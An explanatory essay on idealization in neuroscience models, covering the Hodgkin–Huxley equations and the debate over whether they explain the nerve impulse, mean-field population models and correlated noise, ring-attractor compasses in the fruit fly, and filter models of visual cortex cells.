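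They then separated the sodium and potassium currents. They replaced enough of the sodium in the surrounding fluid to bring sodium to equilibrium at the clamped voltage, leaving mainly potassium current. They subtracted this from the current in normal seawater to get the sodium current, and divided each current by its driving voltage to get the conductances.

The potassium conductance rose after a delay but fell immediately, and raising a simple exponential to the fourth power reproduces this difference. After a tenth of a time constant, (1 − e^(−t))⁴ has reached less than 0.01 percent of its final value, while the falling curve e^(−4t) has already dropped by a third. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted such curves at about a dozen voltages, used them to find α and β at each voltage, and fitted smooth functions to the results. The fourth power still gave slightly too little delay. A fifth or sixth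 power might have fitted better, but they did not think the improvement was worth the added complication.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements from axons held at fixed voltages, where no impulse can occur. They then calculated impulses without adjusting any of the numbers, so the agreement with real impulses is a test of the equations and not merely a fit. To find the speed of a travelling impulse, they had to guess a speed, solve the equation step by step, and see whether the voltage went towards plus or minus infinity. Only the correct speed brought it back to rest. For an axon with a radius of 0.238 mm, the calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, 11 percent slower than the 21.2 metres per second measured in the same axon.

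Some details of the calculated impulse were wrong. Its peak was too sharp, probably because the potassium current began too early. One of Hodgkin and Huxley's calculations supports this explanation. If an experimenter holds the voltage 30 mV below rest and suddenly releases it, both the real axon and the calculated one fire. In this case n starts unusually low, so the potassium current begins later, and the calculated peak was higher and rounder. The calculated exchange of potassium ions across the membrane was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

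### What they left out and what they assumed

The equation's clearest abstraction is that it leaves out the molecules. In 1952 nobody knew what the membrane was made of or how ions crossed it, and the equation does not specify either. Biologists now know that ions pass through channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens and closes. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned channels in their papers.

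The Hodgkin–Huxley equations treat the current as continuous, although ions cross the membrane one at a time. This idealization is harmless here, because a single ion changes the voltage across one square micrometre of membrane by only 0.016 mV, and a millimetre of squid axon has more than a million square micrometres. The equations also use smooth fractions m, h and n, although each channel is either open or shut. Among 100 channels that are open half the time, the number open typically varies by about 5, or 10 percent of the average. Among a million, it varies by 0.1 percent. The equations are therefore least reliable for small patches of membrane, which have few channels. Brown notes that a version with random gates accurately describes the flow through individual channels.

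The assumption that the gates are independent is harder to classify, because it was not known to be false until the 1970s. Hodgkin and Huxley chose it for convenience and warned that their physical picture was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane".

### Constant capacitance

The charge on a capacitor is Q = CV. If both C and V can change, the capacitive current is C dV/dt + V dC/dt. The 1952 equation has only the first term because Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the membrane's capacitance is constant. A real membrane might get thinner or stretch during an impulse, which would change its capacitance.

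Carrillo and Knuuttila (2021), in *An Artifactual Perspective on Idealization*, argue that the assumption of constant membrane capacitance cannot be checked in the usual way, by comparing the model with the world, because Hodgkin and Huxley also needed it to interpret their experiments. With the voltage clamped, they took the remaining current to be ions crossing the membrane, but a membrane that changes shape would also shift the charges beside it and produce a current. Data interpreted using the assumption therefore cannot confirm it. Carrillo and Knuuttila conclude that idealization should not be understood only as distortion. They argue that constant capacitance connected the circuit diagram, the mathematics and the recording equipment, and that dropping it would have disrupted the whole research programme.

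They are right that the assumption served two purposes, but independent evidence limits how wrong it could be. With the voltage clamped 100 mV above rest, or at about +35 mV, the axons passed a steady outward current of roughly 2,000 microamperes per square centimetre. For the missing term V dC/dt to supply that current, the capacitance would have to grow by more than fifty times its normal value every millisecond. Richard Keynes had also measured the movement of the ions, partly with radioactive tracers, and the calculated gain of sodium and loss of potassium per impulse agreed well with his results. A changing capacitance could therefore contribute a little to the recorded currents but could not replace ion movement as their main source.

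Small mechanical changes do accompany the impulse, as Kunihiko Iwasa and Ichiji Tasaki reported for squid axons in 1980. Some researchers have used such findings to build rival theories in which the impulse is a mechanical wave in the membrane. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* observes that scientists usually take the Hodgkin–Huxley model to mirror the real impulse, which would make the impulse purely electrical. Inferring this from the model is one of the mistakes Godfrey-Smith warned about. The equation describes the electrical side of the impulse very well, but that is not evidence that the impulse is only electrical.

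### A warning, and what the channels turned out to be

Near the end of the paper, Hodgkin and Huxley warned against taking the agreement with experiment as a sign that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how permeability changes. They wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have made equally good predictions, so the success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind.

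Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to be careful, because a good fit had already misled them. They had begun with another mechanism, in which a negatively charged carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane. It matched the measured relation between sodium current and voltage reasonably well at 0.2 milliseconds after the voltage changed. But it also implied a large outward current just before the inward one, and they found no outward current that was big enough.

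In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels, and in 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group worked out the structure of a potassium channel by X-ray crystallography. Potassium channels have four subunits arranged around the pore, and in voltage-sensitive ones each subunit has its own voltage sensor. This fits n⁴ strikingly well. But Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it was the simplest that fitted acceptably. A fifth or sixth power fitted better, which would have worried a reader who took the exponent as a count of parts. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls the match between the equations and the channels "merely fortuitous".

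The Hodgkin–Huxley equations treat the sodium channel's activation (m) and inactivation (h) as independent. Hodgkin and Huxley had reasoned that charged gating particles should produce a small current when they move, but could not detect it. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla recorded it in 1973. In 1977 they reported that as sodium channels inactivate, most of this gating charge gets stuck and cannot return promptly when the voltage goes back to rest. If m and h were independent, inactivation would not affect the activating particles. Armstrong and Bezanilla concluded that inactivation depends on activation and gets most of its voltage sensitivity from it.

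Hodgkin and Huxley had considered a coupled scheme, in which they could have described the sodium conductance with one variable and a more complicated equation. This would have corresponded roughly to activating particles that change chemically after they move. They chose two separate variables because these were simpler to apply to the data. The same method therefore gave them an exponent that matched the tissue and a separation of the sodium variables that did not, and the quality of the fit gave no indication of this difference.

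The equations remain in use despite this because m³h reproduces the total sodium current closely enough to predict the squid's impulse. Modellers have used the same form for many other neurons. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens added a second potassium current to describe mollusc neurons that can fire at low rates, which the original equations cannot reproduce. Using the standard sodium terms for the mammalian cortex has been more controversial. In 2006 Björn Naundorf, Fred Wolf and Maxim Volgushev reported that cortical spikes start more abruptly than the equations allow, and proposed that neighbouring sodium channels help one another to open. Critics replied that the spike begins further down the axon and that current spreading back from there makes its start look abrupt. Naundorf, Wolf and Volgushev answered in *Hodgkin and Huxley model* that the critics had assumed the standard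 sodium behaviour despite direct evidence against it.

### Does the model explain the impulse?

Craver argues that the equations describe the impulse but don't explain it. He compares them to the ancient astronomer Ptolemy's system, which predicted the positions of the planets using circles moving on circles that correspond to nothing in the sky. Hodgkin and Huxley found the expressions for m, h and n by fitting curves, and a table of numbers would have served as well. For Craver, a model explains only if its components correspond to those of the mechanism. He calls the 1952 account a sketch, an explanation with gaps that later research on channels filled. He cites Hodgkin and Huxley's own warning. He adds that into the early 1970s, prominent biophysicists asked colleagues who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism.

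Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that lacking this detail does not make the model incomplete. He separates the question of how a single gate works, which the model hardly addresses, from the question of how large numbers of gates together produce an impulse, which it answers. The answer needs only a minimal picture of the gates: each is open or shut, lets one kind of ion through and acts independently of the others. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out the carrier, and they knew that warming the axon greatly speeds up the rise in conductance but hardly changes its maximum, as one would expect if heat makes gates open faster without adding any. Single-channel recordings later confirmed the picture. Fred Sigworth and Neher showed in 1980, without needing to know the channel's structure, that individual sodium channels switch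 on and off at random, and that several hundred such records added together give a smooth current like that of a whole cell.

Levy also points out that Craver's quotation stops too early. Immediately after the warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they did consider it established that simple voltage-dependent changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, likewise argues that the model is causal and in an important sense explanatory.

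According to Craver, an explanation should let us work out what would happen if conditions were different. The equation passes this test for many changes. Halving the sodium outside the axon lowers E_Na by about 17 mV, and the equation then gives a smaller impulse. It gives no impulse if g_Na is set to zero, which is roughly what the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin does. Experimenters also changed the sodium and potassium currents separately, whereas no one could alter one of Ptolemy's circles and watch the planet respond. But no one could have learned from the equation that tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, or what a mutation in the channel would do. Those answers depend on the molecular facts that Craver wants.

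Craver and Levy disagree less than they seem to. Craver grants that the equations explain a good deal when combined with the circuit diagram and an account of membranes and channels, and Levy grants that the model does not explain how a gate works. The model explains the impulse in terms of the currents, but it only describes how the conductances behind those currents depend on voltage.

### Is the axon really at 45 millivolts?

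The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* that computational descriptions of the nervous system are idealizations and are false if taken literally. In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to ask how much of such a description is false. The equations are certainly idealized, since they treat the movement of discrete ions as continuous. If they give a voltage of 45 mV at a certain moment, the question is whether the axon itself is at exactly 45 mV, whether it is only at about 45 mV, or whether voltage is a property of the model and not of the axon at all.

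The history of the model counts against the last option. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the voltage inside an axon in 1939, thirteen years before they published the equations. An electrode measures this voltage without relying on m, h or n, so we could still measure it if we dropped every idealization in the model.

The voltage is therefore best given as "about 45 mV", with a margin of error that depends on the claim. The discreteness of ions adds almost no error in a fibre of that size, but errors of timing can matter a great deal. The voltage climbs by more than 100 mV per millisecond during the upstroke, so a calculated impulse that runs a tenth of a millisecond late will be wrong by over 10 mV at a given instant during the upstroke, even if its peak is nearly perfect. It is much safer to claim that the axon peaks near +40 mV than that it is at 45 mV at time t.

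Kirchhoff, writing about computation in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, holds that no physical system can implement an idealized formal description. Applied to voltage, the argument would rule out an exact match between the axon and the equation, but a physiologist who says "about 45 mV" is not claiming an exact match.

A statement such as "h is now 0.4" is different. No electrode measures h directly. Hodgkin and Huxley inferred it from the size of the sodium current, using an equation that treats inactivation as independent of activation. The statement is a good guide to how much sodium current a further shock could produce. Taken literally, it means that 40% of the blocking particles are out of the way regardless of what the activating particles are doing, which is false of the sodium channel.

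## Averages over infinitely many neurons

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe one patch of one axon. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and nobody can measure all their thresholds and synapses. Theorists who want to explain what that much cortex does therefore often ignore single spikes and describe it by one smoothly varying number, the average firing rate of its neurons. Physicists call this a mean-field model because each unit responds to the average of the others.

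An average over a finite number of noisy neurons is itself noisy, so a perfectly smooth rate would need infinitely many. Having many neurons does not always justify this idealization, although, like the geneticist's infinite population, it looks harmless whenever the real number is large. In one well-studied circuit, a large number turned out not to be necessary.

### Wilson and Cowan's equations

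Wilson and Cowan (1972), in *Excitatory and inhibitory interactions in localized populations of model neurons*, argued that too many cells take part in seeing or remembering for anyone to follow them one by one. They compared the brain to a fluid, whose molecules jitter at random while the fluid as a whole flows smoothly. They described a small patch of cortex by two quantities. E is the proportion of its excitatory cells that fire per unit of time, and I is the same proportion for its inhibitory cells. Their equation for E is:

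τ dE/dt = −E + (k − rE) S(c₁E − c₂I + P)

The expression inside S is the average input to an excitatory cell. Here c₁ and c₂ are the average numbers of synapses the cell receives from excitatory and inhibitory cells, and P is the input from outside the patch. S converts the average input into the proportion of cells that it would make fire. If the cells' thresholds are scattered around a typical value, a weak input reaches almost none of them, a moderate one reaches many and a strong one reaches all, so S is an S-shaped curve that levels off at k. The term rE accounts for cells that have just fired and cannot yet fire again. The term −E makes activity die away without input, at a speed set by τ. The equation for I has the same form.

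These two equations produce behaviour that no cell in the model has by itself. The same input can leave the patch at a low or a high level of activity, depending on what happened before, which is a simple form of memory. A steady input can also set off a rhythm that gets faster as the input gets stronger. Researchers still use the equations to simulate whole brains, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population for each region, as *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI)* describes.

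To average over the cells in a patch, Wilson and Cowan assumed that all of them receive about the same input, which holds only if each cell has very many synapses. They also assumed that the cells are nearly identical, citing recordings by Vernon Mountcastle and by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in which neighbouring cortical cells responded almost identically to the same stimulus. A strongly excited cell is more likely than others to have just fired, so excitation and readiness to fire are correlated. Wilson and Cowan set this correlation to zero, arguing that fluctuations in the inputs and thresholds would keep it very small.

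The equation above smooths activity over a few milliseconds. To check this simplification, they solved a reduced version of the equation on a computer with and without the smoothing. Only the unsmoothed version had a brief oscillation. Its period was twice the time a cell needs to recover after a spike, so probably no more than 6 milliseconds, whereas the oscillations that physiologists record from brain tissue typically have periods of 40 milliseconds or more. The researchers concluded that the lost oscillation probably had no function.

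Wilson and Cowan called their model a treatment of mean values. A mean does not show how far the activity of a patch of cells departs from it on any one occasion. The size of that departure depends on whether the cells' random fluctuations cancel.

### Noise that does not cancel

Suppose that N neurons respond to the same stimulus, that each one's rate varies from trial to trial with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation c. The correlation is 0 if two neurons fluctuate independently and 1 if they fluctuate in perfect step. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of cσ², so:

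variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)cσ²]/N² = σ²(1/N + c(1 − 1/N))

If c is 0, only σ²/N remains, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. If c is positive, the variance never falls below cσ². With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Neurons averaged | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
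| Infinitely many | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, going from a hundred neurons to ten thousand reduces the noise in their average from 0.33 to 0.32. Even with a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in any single pair, the average of an infinite population is as noisy as the average of a hundred independent neurons.

Correlations between real neurons are large enough to matter. Physiologists had noticed that a single neuron can often detect a faint change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can, which was puzzling because an observer who averaged many such neurons should do far better. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded from pairs of neurons during repeated presentations of the same stimulus and found an average correlation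 of 0.12. By the formula above, averaging an unlimited number of such neurons reduces noise no more than averaging about eight independent ones. They concluded that even this weak correlation can substantially limit what a group of neurons can signal.

Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) found the same problem for signals that change over time. When they simulated groups of cortical neurons with realistic correlations, the averaged rate kept much of the variability of a single cell. A mean-field equation leaves out this variability, so its rate is a cleaner signal than cortical tissue can produce.

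A patch of independent neurons meets Laymon's condition for trusting an ideal case, because its average gets steadily closer to the noiseless one as the patch grows. The average of a patch of correlated neurons approaches a noisy limit, so assuming that the patch is infinite does not justify leaving out the noise. The error comes from falsely assuming that the neurons are independent.

The formula relies on idealizations too, because it gives every pair of neurons the same correlation and takes a plain average. Suppose the brain compares two groups of N neurons, one preferring upward motion and the other downward, and all pairs have correlation c, including pairs across the groups. The shared noise then raises or lowers both averages together, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − c)/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. In practice, neurons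 with similar preferences might share more noise with each other than with the other group, and subtraction cannot remove that excess. How much noise remains in a large population therefore depends on which neurons share it and on what the rest of the brain does with their signals.

### A ring that stores a direction

Theorists also relied on large numbers of cells to explain how an animal keeps track of its heading in the dark. Rats and mice have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points in a particular direction. In the 1990s theorists explained these cells with a model called a ring attractor, which arranges the neurons in a circle by preferred direction. The circle describes the connections, and the cells themselves could be scattered anywhere. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, and every neuron inhibits the rest. A group of active neighbours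 therefore keeps itself going and silences the others, so the ring holds a single bump of activity, whose position represents the animal's heading. In one version, two more rings push the bump around, one during clockwise turns and the other during anticlockwise turns.

The bump has to stay wherever the last turn left it. Theorists picture it as a ball on a circular track, where the height of the track is the network's energy, a quantity that the network's activity tends to reduce. The ball stays put everywhere only if the track is level. A ring of infinitely many identical neurons looks the same after any rotation, so its track is level. If the ring has only eight neurons, it looks the same only after rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. A bump centred on a neuron then differs from one centred between two neurons, and usually one of these has lower energy, so the track has eight dips and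 the bump slides into the nearest.

Theorists therefore expected a small ring to make a poor compass. Its bump would drift to one of a few directions whenever the animal stood still. It would get stuck in a dip during slow turns, and during faster turns it would speed up and slow down as it passed each dip.

The neurons also have to be alike, because uneven connections make the track bumpy even in a large ring. Recordings from mammals look less orderly. Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025) write in *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits* that these recordings apparently lack the symmetry such models require.

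### The ring in the fly's brain

Seelig and Jayaraman reported in 2015, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, that fruit flies have such a bump. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a ball floating on air, and the scene on a screen around the fly turned as it did. A fluorescent protein showed which cells were active. The cells they watched, now called compass neurons, each send dendrites to one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A bump of activity about 80 degrees wide moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

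Only one bump appeared even when the screen showed many objects or two identical stripes, so the bump was not a picture of the scene. When the experimenters suddenly moved a lone stripe, the bump moved to match. In darkness it followed the fly's own turns, with an error that grew over time. When the fly stopped walking in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

Two papers in 2017 described neurons that move the bump. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found cells that respond both to the fly's heading and to turns in one direction, and that connect to the compass neurons in a way that would move the bump. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) showed that stimulating such cells shifted the heading signal by predictable amounts. The fly needed these cells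 to track its heading properly in the dark. The circuit closely resembled models that theorists had proposed for rodents.

Researchers can now check the ring against a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a piece of brain and the synapses between them. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* shows that a table of the fly's connections has no visible ring pattern until the analyst orders the neurons by preferred direction, so the sorting itself might create the ring. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, provide good evidence against this. They worked out each neuron's position on the ring from its connections alone. In the two flies with independent anatomical labels, the agreement between positions and labels was 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for shuffled labels.

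The ring therefore exists in the fly's brain as well as in the model. It also physically lies in a circle, which the model did not require. The evidence is less direct in other animals. Nobody has yet measured how mammalian head-direction cells connect to one another. Siyuan Mei and colleagues found that the zebrafish compass, which had seemed to be a single ring, has three rings intermingled in one structure, according to AlphaGalileo's 2026 press release *Neuroscience*.

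The review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes the head-direction system as arguably the most direct and compelling evidence that brains contain continuous attractors. It also warns against assuming that the fly's circuit does only what the model does. The circuit may help track the fly's position as well as its heading, in which case its activity may not be confined to a ring of states.

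### Four neurons are enough

The fly's ring is very small, with fewer than 50 compass neurons in eight groups (Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues, 2024, *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*). Under the classical theory, its bump of activity should tend to settle at eight directions, 45 degrees apart.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for this in ten flies that walked and paused in the dark. They compared the bump's position at the start and end of each pause. Most drifts were close to zero, and the bump did not collect at particular directions. In several flies the bump also kept pace with slow turns and moved evenly through fast ones. Seelig and Jayaraman had seen it miss very small or slow turns, but they thought that walking on a ball might explain some of the error. Noorman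 and colleagues put most weight on their best flies, which is reasonable because flaws in the apparatus are unlikely to make an inaccurate compass look accurate.

They then showed mathematically that a small ring can have a perfectly level track. In their model, the connection between two neurons has strength (J_I + J_E cos d)/N, where d is the angle between their preferred directions. J_I is negative and represents inhibition that all the neurons share, while J_E sets the strength of the local excitation. For a ring of N neurons, exactly N − 3 values of J_E make the track level. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. The smallest ring that works has four neurons and needs J_E = 4.

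The four-neuron ring is simple enough to solve by hand. Its neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each receives a constant input C and is silent if its total input is below zero. Suppose that the neurons at 0 and 90 degrees are active, at rates a and b. The cosine is 1 for a neuron's connection to itself and 0 for its connection to a neighbour 90 degrees away, so the rate a stays constant if:

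a = a + (J_I/4)(a + b) + C

The a on each side cancels, leaving a + b = −4C/J_I. The equation for the neuron at 90 degrees gives the same condition. The connections therefore fix the sum of the two rates but not how it is split between them. If the sum is 10 spikes per second, rates of 10 and 0 represent a heading of 0 degrees, 5 and 5 represent 45 degrees, and 8 and 2 represent 14 degrees. The total input to the neuron at 180 degrees is −a, so it reaches zero just as the neuron at 0 degrees falls silent. The next pair then becomes active, so four neurons can represent every heading.

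This works only if J_E is exactly 4. If it is 1 percent too low, the difference between a and b shrinks with a time constant of 10 seconds, while the model's neurons respond in a tenth of a second. A stored heading of 14 degrees drifts to about 33 degrees in 10 seconds and ends up at 45. If J_E is 1 percent too high, the difference grows, and the heading drifts to 0 degrees. An error of 10 percent makes the drift about ten times faster.

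For a given optimal J_E, the tuning error that a ring can tolerate grows in proportion to its number of neurons, and so does its resistance to random noise. How much extra neurons help against noise probably depends on which neurons share the noise, as it does when averaging over neurons. Noise common to the whole ring would make the bump taller or shorter without moving it, but noise shared only by neighbours could push the bump sideways, and adding neurons would then help less.

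Infinitely many neurons are therefore unnecessary for holding a heading at any angle. A large population makes the model tolerant of imprecise connections and noise, and a small network has to make up for its lower tolerance with precise tuning. Noorman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fly relies on such tuning. Their flies' bumps drifted less than the noisy model predicts, and they suggest that individual neurons may have properties, missing from the model, that help hold the bump in place.

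### Models built on the real wiring

Biswas and colleagues asked whether the fly's actual connections could form an exact ring attractor. They averaged the connections among the compass neurons and inhibitory neurons called Δ7 so that all eight groups were alike. They then found that four scaling factors, one for each type of connection, could turn synapse counts into strengths that let the bump rest at any angle. This shows that the fly's wiring is compatible with a continuous compass, but the averaging removed the irregularities most likely to disrupt one. Yad and Nabila mention more recent work which found that uneven wiring can hide a symmetry that still supports a ring attractor.

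A connectome does not show how excitable each neuron is or how strong each synapse is, so modellers have to choose these values. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, warns that modellers often adjust the values until a model with the real wiring works, then test scrambled wirings with the same values, which favours the real wiring. Liu also tuned each wiring separately and, where independent measurements existed, allowed only values consistent with them. Under every procedure Liu tried, the model needed the real layout of the compass circuit to sustain a bump of activity. But the same approach overturned a claim about the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the fly. The model with the real output wiring was 0.09 more accurate than one with shuffled wiring under the usual procedure, but 0.09 less accurate when Liu allowed only realistic values.

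Yad and Nabila obtained a less clear result by training networks to remember a heading. In earlier work, a network with the real wiring did better than 24 of 30 networks whose wiring was shuffled while keeping each neuron's number of connections. That result is too weak to establish an advantage. Networks with heavily shuffled wiring could also learn to hold a heading, but they stored it on a distorted loop of states instead of a round ring. Perhaps training each neuron's strength separately can partly make up for a missing ring.

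Their 2026 study shows that the trained networks are delicate. They built networks on the wiring of four flies and trained them to an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Making all the connections 1 percent stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved a trained network's settings to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, about the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Networks also failed on a second map of the same fly's brain that included weak connections the first had filtered out. Training with random noise made the networks sturdier but less accurate. At the lowest noise level, the usual error rose from 0.6 to 7.9 degrees, while the error after weakening all the connections by 5 percent fell from 67 to 46.

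A living fly's synapses almost certainly vary by more than 1 percent, so this fragility should not be attributed to the fly. The real circuit either has some way of keeping itself tuned, or it drifts and uses landmarks to correct itself. Yad and Nabila analyzed compass recordings from 15 other flies and found that over 40 seconds the mean squared error grew about eight times larger in darkness than with a bright visual cue. That figure includes periods when the flies were turning. In nine flies with long enough periods without turning, they could not establish that darkness added any drift. Much of the error may therefore come from the brain's measurement of turning speed, as Noorman and colleagues also suspected. The recordings so far cannot distinguish a level track from one with dips too shallow to move the bump during a short pause.

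## Filters and normalization in the visual cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made some of the recordings that Wilson and Cowan cited when they treated the cells of a patch as alike. Their work also led to the standard model of a single cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In this model the cell is a filter. The modeller assigns a weight to each point in a small part of the image, multiplies the brightness at each point by its weight, and adds up the products to predict how strongly the cell will fire.

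### Simple cells

In the late 1950s Hubel and Wiesel put microelectrodes into V1 of anaesthetised cats and projected patterns onto a screen. Spots of light, which drive retinal cells well, had little effect at first. Then one cell fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into the projector. They worked out that it was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge. Most of the cells they studied next preferred a bar or an edge at a particular angle.

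Hubel and Wiesel called some of these cells simple. A cell's receptive field is the part of the scene where light affects its firing. According to the definition that Carandini, Demb and colleagues quote in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005), a cell is simple if its receptive field divides into separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, the effects of light add up within each region, the two kinds of region counteract each other, and a map of the regions predicts how the cell will respond to still or moving spots of various shapes. Hubel and Wiesel called cells that failed any of these conditions complex. A typical complex cell responds to a bar at a particular angle, whether the bar is light or dark. Physiologists who use these definitions find about as many simple cells as complex ones.

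Suppose, for example, that a cell's field consists of three vertical strips with weights −1, 2 and −1, and let 1 stand for bright and −1 for dark. A bright bar on the middle strip with dark strips on both sides gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Uniform brightness gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A dark bar on a bright background gives −4, which the modeller replaces with 0 because no cell can fire a negative number of spikes. A horizontal bar crosses all three strips, so its effects cancel. Modellers describe a complex cell with two such filters, one shifted sideways relative to the other. They square the two results before adding them, so a dark bar counts as much as a bright one.

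The filter abstracts from the cell's synapses and the circuit around it. It also idealizes the cell by using fixed weights, as though nothing else in the scene could change how the cell responds to light at a given point. If the fourth condition holds, an experimenter can map a cell with spots and then calculate its response to any picture. The filter correctly predicts the angle and width of the stripes that a simple cell prefers.

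### How the experiments helped to make the cells simple

The definition of a simple cell keeps some failures from counting against the model. David Tolhurst, in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, points out that on a strict reading, any cell that the map mispredicts must be complex, so physiologists are bound to understand simple cells. In 1983 Andrew Dean and Tolhurst found a continuous range of cells between the two classes. Mapping can hide this range because experimenters typically subtract a cell's responses to dark spots from its responses to bright ones. A point where the cell responds to both then looks like a point where it responds weakly to one.

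The choice of test images also matters. Physiologists mostly used spots, bars and gratings (parallel light and dark stripes). Any image is a sum of gratings, so a cell's responses to gratings determine its response to every image, but only if the cell is linear. Testing every image is impossible, as Olshausen shows in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004), because a patch of only 8 by 8 points with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ versions. Olshausen also asks whether the categories of simple and complex cells are real or result from stimulating neurons with bars.

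Experimenters searching with a single electrode tend to find cells that fire often, but estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that the average cortical cell in primates fires less than once per second. The animals were also often anaesthetised, so they were not looking around or attending to anything.

In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta treats simple cells as a case of modelling and experimental design working together. She argues that scientists, through the conditions they impose, partly generate the stable relationships they report. She calls her position haptic realism, after the sense of touch, because we learn about an object by handling it and may change it in the process.

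The filter estimated for a V1 cell depends partly on the stimuli used to estimate it. Stephen David, Jack Gallant and a colleague estimated the filters of the same V1 cells from gratings and from natural images. The patterns that excited a cell stayed much the same, so its preferred angle is not an artefact of the gratings. The patterns that inhibited it changed in complicated ways, and a filter estimated from one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind best.

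### Photographs and films

The filter model works better before signals reach the cortex, as in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the retina to V1. Valerio Mante recorded LGN cells' responses to a Tarzan cartoon and to film from a camera on a roaming cat's head. A fixed filter predicted the timing of the responses but not their size. The predictions improved when Mante let the filter's sensitivity vary with local brightness and contrast (the difference between light and dark), even though both models had the same number of parameters to fit to the films.

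In V1, Smyth and colleagues flashed 500 photographs at anaesthetised ferrets for a tenth of a second each. For their best-predicted cell, a simple cell, a linear filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual responses, so the filter accounted for about 53 percent of the variation. Responses to films were harder to predict. David and Gallant reported in 2005 that a more elaborate model of both simple and complex cells captured about 40 percent of the variation that any model could have explained, after allowing for noise. In V4, a later visual area, Gallant found that a similar model captured about 10 percent.

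Olshausen and David Field used figures like these to work out roughly how much of V1 is not understood. They estimated that electrodes miss 5 to 10 percent of cells because their spikes are small, another 5 to 10 percent because they do not respond to the test stimuli, and 50 to 60 percent because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap, they assumed that physiologists had adequately sampled 40 percent of the cells. The models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variation in those cells, or 12 to 16 percent of the total, leaving about 85 percent unexplained.

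This is an estimate of how much we don't know, and it treats every unsampled cell as wholly unexplained. If the missed cells behave like the recorded ones, the unexplained share falls to between 60 and 70 percent. Tolhurst and Olshausen drew different conclusions from such results within the same review. Tolhurst saw no sign in the ferret data that nonlinear effects change what basically triggers a simple cell. Olshausen had compared a simple-cell model with recordings from anaesthetised cats watching films and found correlations mostly below 0.5, some of them near zero. The model missed whole bursts of firing and predicted others that did not occur. He attributed this to the rest of the network, since less than 5 percent of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes from the LGN. His version of the model left out normalization, a known influence of other cells, so its failures are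 stronger evidence against the bare filter than against the standard model of the time.

### Finding edges with a Laplacian

A filter describes which patterns drive a cell but not what purpose the response serves. In 1980 David Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed that the filters of early vision find edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. The second derivative of brightness measures how the slope of brightness changes. It is positive where brightness begins to climb and negative where the climb levels off, so it crosses zero in the middle of the edge. The Laplacian extends this to a flat image by adding the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Alone, it would respond to every speckle, so Marr and Hildreth first blurred the image with bell-shaped, or Gaussian, weights. The combined operation is called the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

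Suppose six points in a row have brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20. Blurring replaces each value with a quarter of its left neighbour plus half of itself plus a quarter of its right neighbour, which gives 10, 10, 12.5, 17.5, 20, 20. The second derivative at each point is the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the point itself, which gives 0, 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5, 0. The sign changes where the brightness jumps. The two steps are equivalent to one filter with weights ¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼, whose centre and surroundings have opposite signs. Many cells in the retina and the LGN have receptive fields of this kind. Marr and Hildreth suggested that these cells supply the filtered values and that simple cells detect the changes of sign.

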